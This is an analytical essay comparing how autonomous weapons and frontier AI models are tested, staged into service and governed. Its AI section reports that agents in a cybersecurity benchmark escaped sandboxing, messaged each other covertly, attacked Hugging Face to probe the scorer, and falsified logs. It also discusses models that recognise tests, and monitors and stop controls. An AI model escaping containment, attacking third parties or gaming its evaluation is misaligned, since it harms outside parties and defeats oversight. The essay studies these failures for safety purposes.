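The fictional drone from the range test would also behave differently over a crowded town, but it has no representation of being in a test. Its recognizer scores pictures of an empty square exactly as it would score the same pictures in a war. Surrogate buses that look real enough to the camera will therefore cause the same mistakes as real ones.

Adding buses to a test of a model that recognizes tests might not help, because the model could respond to any remaining sign that the scene is staged. Testers would have to remove every such sign, including ones they don't know about. A fault might also show up only when nobody is looking for it, so a test that finds no faults is less informative for such a model than for a drone.

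A system doesn't need much intelligence to recognize a test, however. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. A contractor could likewise program a weapon to behave differently during tests. A learned controller might also come to depend on a feature of the test range by accident. For instance, if it trains only with a runtime monitor fitted, it may learn to make unsafe maneuvers because the monitor always intervenes. Testers can check for this by changing the feature and seeing whether the controller behaves differently. A future weapon that used a language model to plan its missions might infer that it was being tested, perhaps from the wording of its orders.

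### The July 2026 incident

The test that went most wrong was a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to attack software inside a sandbox and retrieve a hidden string that proves it succeeded. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 8 July and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

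About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

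Difficult tasks played a large part. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. Most already had the string they needed but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they kept working, many of them for days, without improving their scores.

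This is probably the best-documented case of software doing something like unbounded pursuit. The agents had an objective, no rule that made them stop, and an area they were supposed to stay in. The case suggests that the geofenced chases should include some runs with a target the drone can never catch, to test whether it stops chasing. These runs would be easy to add.

The isolation had failed well before July. Agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in mid-May and had reached the internet by late May. An internal team noticed some of this. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security staff repaired the affected service without realizing that agents had been using it to communicate, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI's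 own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

METR's account also has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it notes. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. In about 7 percent of the records they evaluated, the agents had successfully falsified small parts. A weapons team has less reason to expect forgery, but it should still record a flight on equipment that the autonomy software can't write to.

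The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had described incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

### What a working sandbox would have hidden

The agents could attack a real company only once they could reach one. If the sandbox had worked, its logs would have recorded agents trying to get out, much as a geofence records a drone reaching it, but not 700 agents cooperating against a company unrelated to their tasks. The argument from missing conditions was largely right about this behavior, and OpenAI learned how far its agents would go because a safety measure failed.

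The contained tests hid how serious the behavior would become, but not that it existed. When OpenAI went back over its records, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorized communication had both increased during a training run that helped produce the main model involved. As with Patriot, records from before the accident already contained much of the pattern.

Testers also assumed that the containment worked when they interpreted results. If agents share discoveries, a score no longer measures what one agent can do alone. Drone test teams have the same problem. If a drone's termination receiver has failed, flights the team thought were safe were not, and if interference from another aircraft reaches the drone, the results may also be wrong.

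OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet, and it has its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find gaps in the isolation. A weapons team could usefully do the same by trying to defeat its own geofence before relying on it in any other test.

Even so, on 20 September a configuration error let another model in training reach the internet. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitors, they raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape from the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI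 had used what it learned from the July incident to improve its monitoring.

After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it has built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Like a flight-termination receiver, the control doesn't depend on the project it has to stop. But a range safety officer can calculate how far a weapon could travel during a delay and move the geofence inwards to match, whereas nobody knows how to make the equivalent calculation for what an agent could do in 35 seconds.

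### Safety cases for AI models

Safety cases are newer to frontier AI than to weapons, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about their use in frontier AI as nascent. A safety case for an AI model can argue that the model is unable to cause harm, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, or that the model can be trusted not to. These arguments differ greatly in how well they hold up in untested conditions.

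An **argument from inability** is the argument that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. It is strongest when the limit is physical. A munition with fuel for 24 kilometres can't hit a town 100 kilometres away, whatever its software does. The evidence for a model is usually weaker, because it consists of failed attempts. The model may have held back, or it may succeed with more time or help. METR found that the agents in July reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, so a developer that had tested each agent separately would have underestimated them.

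An **argument from safeguards** claims that something would stop the harm if the model attempted it. Testers can check this by attacking the safeguards directly, without needing to know what the model would choose to do. The argument extends to untested conditions only if the safeguards are present there and still work. In July, the test plan called for isolation, but the sandbox was not isolated. Monitoring may also get worse over time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

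An **argument from trustworthiness** is that the model could cause the harm and nothing would stop it, but it wouldn't. This is the weakest argument for untested conditions because it rests almost entirely on how the model has behaved in tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. The equivalent argument for a weapon is that its recognizer won't select a bus in traffic, but the evidence usually comes from places with less traffic. For conditions the tests didn't cover, a case for either kind of system should therefore rely on inability and safeguards, and claim no more than those can support.

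OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

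The documents would cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team would look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. Any senior reviewer could veto the run. If nobody responded to a priority alert in time, training would pause automatically.

These are good answers to some of the failures in the Nimrod safety case. Preparing a safety case before each run also makes sense because the July harm occurred during testing, long before any release. However, the reviewers with a veto would be OpenAI's own research, safety and science leaders, who would also have a stake in finishing the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the case but could not veto the run.

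OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognize tests and to block a run when recognition passes a set threshold, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If developers measure recognition only by what models write, they could stay below the threshold by accidentally training models not to mention it. The proposal partly guards against this by keeping automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so training won't directly reward the model for leaving such mentions out of its reasoning.

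The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers models already released outside the company, and internal ones only in some cases. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this.

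### Where the comparison is weak

Tests of AI models can be repeated much faster than tests of weapons. OpenAI could launch tens of thousands of agents within days, whereas a munition team would need years for as many firings. But runs count as separate trials only if they are independent, and 1,200 agents that read one another's messages are closer to one large trial than to 1,200 small ones.

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes classifiers that scan this activity for signs of trouble. OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of the activity they clear for further review, which lets it estimate how much they miss. A drone's recognizer is also a neural network, so its makers could do much of this in bench tests. The computing power may not be available in flight, since a small munition has little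 to spare. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

A company can withdraw a released model in minutes if the model runs only on the company's computers, but it can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. Munitions are in between, because an army can order a faulty batch back to the depot but can't recall munitions that the enemy has captured or that are already in the air without a radio link.

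The problem is harder for AI developers because people will ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything, so its tests sample an even smaller share of the conditions it will meet than a munition's tests do. A munition has one function, and its approval can limit it to attacking trucks in open desert. A weapons team that can set such narrow limits, and trust its users to respect them, has an advantage that most AI developers lack.

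The largest difference is that a weapon is supposed to cause harm. In most uses of an AI model, any attack is a failure, so a monitor can stop every attack without identifying the target. Cybersecurity tests are an exception, because the agent is supposed to attack its assigned target and nothing else. But testers can still give the sandbox a list of the machines the agent may attack. A drone has to identify rocket launchers itself, because nobody can list in advance the ones it will find.

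## Should weapons be fielded in stages, with combat as the last test?

A force can field a weapon with one narrow function gradually, much as an AI developer gives a new model to its own staff before the public. In **staged fielding**, the force first uses a system for narrow purposes and expands its use as evidence accumulates. Some of that evidence comes from combat, so the order of the stages affects who is nearby when the weapon makes its first mistakes.

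Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, argue that states should field AI-enabled weapons gradually, within clearly defined operating limits, because nobody can fully replicate the conditions of war before deployment. A companion article, *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, quotes a 2021 proposal with two parts. "Graded autonomy" slowly lets a machine do riskier tasks unsupervised, as hospitals do with trainee doctors. "Limited capability fielding" enables only some of the machine's functions at first, while testers keep working on those that need stronger evidence.

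### Certifying one task at a time

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends **task-based certification**, which approves a system for specific tasks in limited operations and adds more tasks as the system matures. Testers break a mission into smaller tasks and set measures for each, such as accuracy or time to completion. They withhold the certificate for any task where the evidence is too weak. The department compares this to how people earn qualifications during training. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the machine, because human trainees start with general knowledge, such as what a helicopter is, that a machine may lack.

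Suppose a navy buys an interceptor, a small drone that chases attack drones and rams them. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) reports that a California company developed a real interceptor, Merops, for Ukraine. Before the navy's first interceptor goes to sea, it might write a schedule like this.

| Stage | Place | Human role | Evidence needed to move on | What suspends the stage |
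| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Closed sea area without crewed traffic | Approves every attack | 300 proposed attacks in a row on real or surrogate attack drones, and abort orders that work | A proposal to attack anything else |
| 2 | The same area | Watches and can veto | 300 clean attacks, some under jamming, plus a clean trial on the coast with firing disabled | A wrong attack, or a veto that arrives too late |
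| 3 | Coastal waters with fishing boats, birds and a few helicopters | Approves every attack again | A clean trial in the port with firing disabled | A proposal to attack a crewed aircraft or a boat |
| 4 | A port beside an airport | Approves every attack | No further widening planned | The same, or a change in local air traffic |

The interceptor's only task throughout is to stop propeller-driven attack drones. Each step changes either the human role or the location. When the interceptor moves to the coast, the operator goes back to approving every attack, so that a person has a chance to catch new kinds of error before the interceptor acts on them.

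The schedule requires a trial with firing disabled in each new place before the interceptor may attack anything there, because even 600 clean attacks over an empty sea would provide very little evidence of how it would perform at a port.

Suppose 200 civilian aircraft pass the port each day. After 15 days without a wrong selection, the team has 3,000 clean passes, and by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or one wrong selection every five days. To support a claim of at most one wrong selection a year, the team would need about 219,000 clean passes, which would take three years at that port even if every pass counted as a separate trial.

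This is why the operator still approves every attack in the last stage. If she rejected nine out of ten wrong proposals, the team could support the same claim after about 110 days. But the team would have to measure how often she rejects them, because the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 also had the power not to fire.

The navy should write the criteria for suspension before fielding, since a commander under attack will be reluctant to add them later. One wrong attack on a crewed aircraft is an obvious criterion. For smaller errors, the criteria should set a numerical limit. If the developers claim one error in 1,000 proposals and two occur in the first 100, the claim is probably false, because a system with that error rate would make two or more errors in 100 proposals less than 1 percent of the time.

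The Department of Defense also suggests plotting major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time to predict when a system will be good enough. It warns that most models used for this don't account for changes in the environment. The navy therefore can't use steady improvement at sea to predict when a system will be ready to enter the port.

None of this helps much with escalation. A commander would learn how a rival responds to a mistaken attack only by making one.

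### Who decides when to widen

Some current American policy resembles staged fielding. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release on counter-drone weapons reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, tells officials to use interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing supports "low or manageable risk". Officials may reuse test data from comparable decisions, and the services repeat a weapons safety review only if a material change creates a new risk. Reusing data is sensible if "comparable" includes the surroundings, so that data from a desert base doesn't count towards approval at a port.

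The incentives mostly favor wider use. Vincent reported that Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Recording that risk is reasonable, because an undefended base may lose people. But a fair comparison also needs a record of approvals that turned out badly, which the Senate's proposed incident repository could provide.

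The organization that fields autonomous weapons may also test them. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes plans for one task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. This would bring users and testers closer together and probably speed up repairs, but it would also give the people who judge the evidence a stake in moving to the next stage. Later stages also depend on monitoring, which the government survey of AI projects suggests is far from assured.

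### What ordinary tests still catch

Recent American tests have exposed many faults without civilians, enemies or live warheads. In May 2025, 30 Navy drone boats rejected their inputs during an exercise and idled in the water, creating a hazard for other vessels. Crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The boats relied on software from Anduril, an American defense company. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

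Two more accidents followed that year. In the first, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Weeks later, a drone boat stalled during a test off California, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report, quotes no official explanation, but it cites an anonymous source who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

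In November 2025 Anduril's Altius drones crashed twice in tests, and one nosedived 8,000 feet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

The argument from missing conditions is no reason to skip tests like these, because software that fails to communicate with a boat's engine will fail on an empty range as well as in a war. But we can learn almost nothing from the accidents about whether the boats would attack the wrong ship, because none of these tests required the boats to choose between ships.

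According to TBPN Digest (2025), Anduril founder Palmer Luckey replied that such setbacks are a normal part of development and that a boat that stops after a faulty command has behaved correctly. Stopping is a good fallback in an exercise, but 30 motionless boats in a strait under fire would be easy targets.

Frequent failure is more acceptable on a test range, where the company loses a drone, than in combat, where other people would suffer the consequences. The Department of Defense warns that an impatient "fail fast" culture can produce fragile systems that fail in safety-critical ways.

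The public record of test failures in 2026 is thinner, and much of it comes from Drone Dominance, a series of Pentagon contests for cheap attack drones. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that drones in the first round had to find stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away without jamming, and one target in an urban setting. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) instead describes heavy interference in which radio-controlled entries lost control. Both accounts could be right if conditions varied between missions, but a commander would need to know which drones had faced jamming.

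The program's manager told senators that the ranking was only a "snapshot" of performance in the chosen missions. Yet the Pentagon uses the rankings to decide how many drones to buy. After a later round, it ordered 14,000 from one company and 8,000 from another. Orders that large give a contest much the same effect as a fielding decision, so its results should come with a list of the conditions it left out.

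### What combat has taught

Russia's war in Ukraine has produced by far the most public experience with armed drones. The Straits Times cites an estimate that drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties. This shows how much drones matter, but it doesn't measure how often they hit their targets, and people steer many of the drones.

Hit rates are harder to find. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Even if that is accurate, it measures how often drones reach targets that people chose, not how often a drone attacks something no one chose, such as a tractor.

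People also hear more about the drones that succeed. Suppose a unit flies 1,000 attacks and 400 hit their target. If it reports 90 percent of the hits, because they make good videos, but only 30 percent of the misses, the reports contain 360 hits and 180 misses. The hit rate then appears to be 67 percent instead of 40 percent.

Those who report combat results often have something to gain. In September 2026, Ukraine claimed that one of its drone boats had destroyed another drone boat with a machine gun. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) describes this as the first such kill. A government at war has much more reason to announce a success like this than to announce failed attempts.

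Manufacturers have similar incentives. Anduril says its Altius drones hit a significant number of Russian targets, but Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because Russian jamming cut their communications and they often couldn't strike, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Both could be true, since a drone can hit many targets and still fail too often to be worth using. Combat exposed the drones' serious weakness to jamming, and the security service was a better source on it than Anduril because it had lost drones that way.

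Some Ukrainian drones can now continue to their targets on their own if jamming cuts the link to the operator in the last kilometre, perhaps using a stored library of permitted targets. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, describes these drones in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Without the link, the operator may not see what the drone hits, so combat records are likely to be least complete for the attacks in which the software did the most.

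There is even less public evidence about autonomous weapons from the 2026 American war with Iran. A Pentagon official said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The report also mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, beside an Iranian naval base. Nothing in it suggests that an autonomous weapon chose the school. Some targeting experts hope automated checks against public maps will flag such mistakes for a person to review. Used this way, AI could only prevent attacks.

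Combat lessons also go out of date quickly. One company built a prototype bomber drone in two and a half weeks for a Pentagon contest in November 2026, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon's bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. An enemy can change its jamming or decoys just as fast, so last year's hit rate may not apply to the current drone and enemy.

Six of the eight suppliers in that contest were Ukrainian. Their experience is valuable, but it comes mostly from one war against one enemy. A recognizer's success at finding Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields is not evidence that it can tell a missile boat from a ferry in the Taiwan Strait.

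### Field early, field narrowly or ban

Supporters of early fielding start from the harm that delay can do. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, calls the matter urgent because adversaries are expanding their drone forces at an alarming rate, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. If a tested human crew shoots down half of the attack drones and a partly tested interceptor would shoot down most of them, waiting for more tests also harms people, because more drones get through.

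Horowitz adds that people tend to judge new weapons against perfection. About 40 armed forces have had autonomous weapons since the 1980s, mostly defensive guns such as Phalanx. A radar-homing missile already finishes its attack without supervision, even if the radar is on top of a school. He wants new systems to be at least as good as existing ones, so he isn't arguing for skipping tests. He expects armed forces to insist on reliability because their members' lives depend on it.

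That incentive is real, but it works best for failures that soldiers notice. A weapon that destroys the wrong truck in a foreign village may cause its users no trouble. The US Navy badly wanted the Mark 14 torpedo to work, but it still blamed its captains before it looked for faults in the torpedo. The long record of Phalanx is also mainly evidence about shooting down incoming missiles at sea. Davidovic and Regan add that hurrying may make rivals feel threatened and rush their own weapons into service with even less testing.

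Davidovic and Regan would field autonomous weapons only under conditions the evidence covers. Cummings, who drew lessons for weapons from self-driving cars, also prefers rigorous testing and governance to outright bans, because civilians use AI so widely.

Narrow envelopes are a problem because the enemy helps choose where the fighting happens. A force losing a town may have an interceptor certified only for use at sea. The companion article partly addresses this by asking reviewers to compare a weapon with the available alternatives, including people, and to accept some risk of failure if the system fails "gracefully", without causing harm or endangering the wider operation. If soldiers with machine guns would endanger more people in that town than the interceptor would, the comparison could justify widening its envelope, though the force would still need evidence from somewhere similar.

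Others would ban some or all of these weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants to prohibit them all. The Red Cross would ban only those that are unpredictable or directly target people. The case against unpredictable weapons is that a commander has to judge before an attack whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. She has no sound basis for that judgment if nobody could test what the weapon does, even if the attack is a planned stage of fielding.

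A defender of staged fielding can reply that a weapon can usually be tested for at least some settings. The interceptor's effects over a closed sea are fairly easy to predict, even if its effects over a port aren't. The Red Cross partly agrees. For the weapons it wouldn't ban, it proposes limits on targets, duration and area, and use only where civilians are absent. These limits are close to the first two stages of the interceptor's schedule. The two sides disagree mainly about weapons that target people, and about whether a treaty or each force's own policy should set the limits. A treaty has a clear advantage because a commander can't waive it when the fighting goes badly.

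Narrow fielding seems the best policy for the interceptor because its targets have nobody aboard and its early mistakes over an empty sea would mostly waste interceptors. Defenses like this one have the strongest case for early fielding. A ban is easiest to justify for weapons that would search for people in towns, because testers can't recreate those conditions and a mistake kills a civilian.

### Are civilians the test subjects?

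If combat is the last test, the people living nearby are part of it. Medical researchers have to obtain consent, submit their plans to an ethics committee and stop a trial that harms its subjects. A family under a loitering munition's flight path has none of these protections. The comparison with trainee doctors also fails here, because a patient normally agrees to treatment and stands to benefit from it.

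A commander could answer that every weapon has to be used in war for the first time, and that she is using the munition to win a battle, not to study it. This is fair if she already has good grounds to believe the weapon is acceptable in that place. Recording what it does is then ordinary care, and choosing not to observe it would be worse. But if she has no such grounds and uses the weapon to find out whether it is acceptable, she is experimenting on people who can't refuse. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether she would still approve the attack if she knew the data would be lost.

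Who benefits also matters. Residents of a city under drone attack may want an imperfect interceptor overhead, and they can at least hold their own government accountable for the interceptor's errors. People in enemy territory bear the risk of a loitering munition, while the force that launched it gets the protection and the data.

Even when using the weapon is justified, the force should investigate whether a fault in it caused any civilian deaths, and suspend it if the criteria require that. Otherwise civilians will have borne the risk without the force learning from it, and more may die from the same error.

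### A system in demand

The Department of Defense gives its own example of the dilemma, in which forces want an autonomous system for an upcoming combat operation. The system has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but deploying it immediately could save lives. The department asks whether using it would be ethical and leaves the question open.

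Suppose a base expects to lose 20 people to attack drones over ten nights, and the interceptor would save 15 of them. Medical helicopters will make 100 flights over the same ten nights, with four people on each. In a firing-disabled trial, the interceptor tracked 60 helicopter flights without selecting any as a target, so its error rate could be as high as 5 percent. At that rate, it would shoot down five helicopters and kill 20 people, more than it would save. At 1 percent, it would kill four. The commander can't tell which rate is closer to the truth because the trial was too short.

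She could allow partial use by switching the interceptors off whenever a helicopter is near. If that reduces protection by a third, the interceptors still save ten people, and the helicopters are safe as long as everyone follows the rule and the switch works. This is task-based certification under pressure, since she approves only the part of the task that the evidence supports.

The earlier unintended behavior is the harder problem in this example because it has already happened, whereas an untested condition might turn out to be harmless. If engineers know that the interceptor chased two flocks of birds because of a bad size estimate, they can correct it, test the correction and keep the interceptor away from birds until they have finished. If they don't know the cause, the commander can't exclude the conditions that trigger the behavior. Waiving the senior review would get the interceptor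 to the base sooner, but she still wouldn't know what those conditions are. She should then rely only on limits that hold whatever the software does, such as giving the interceptor too little fuel to reach the helicopters' route.
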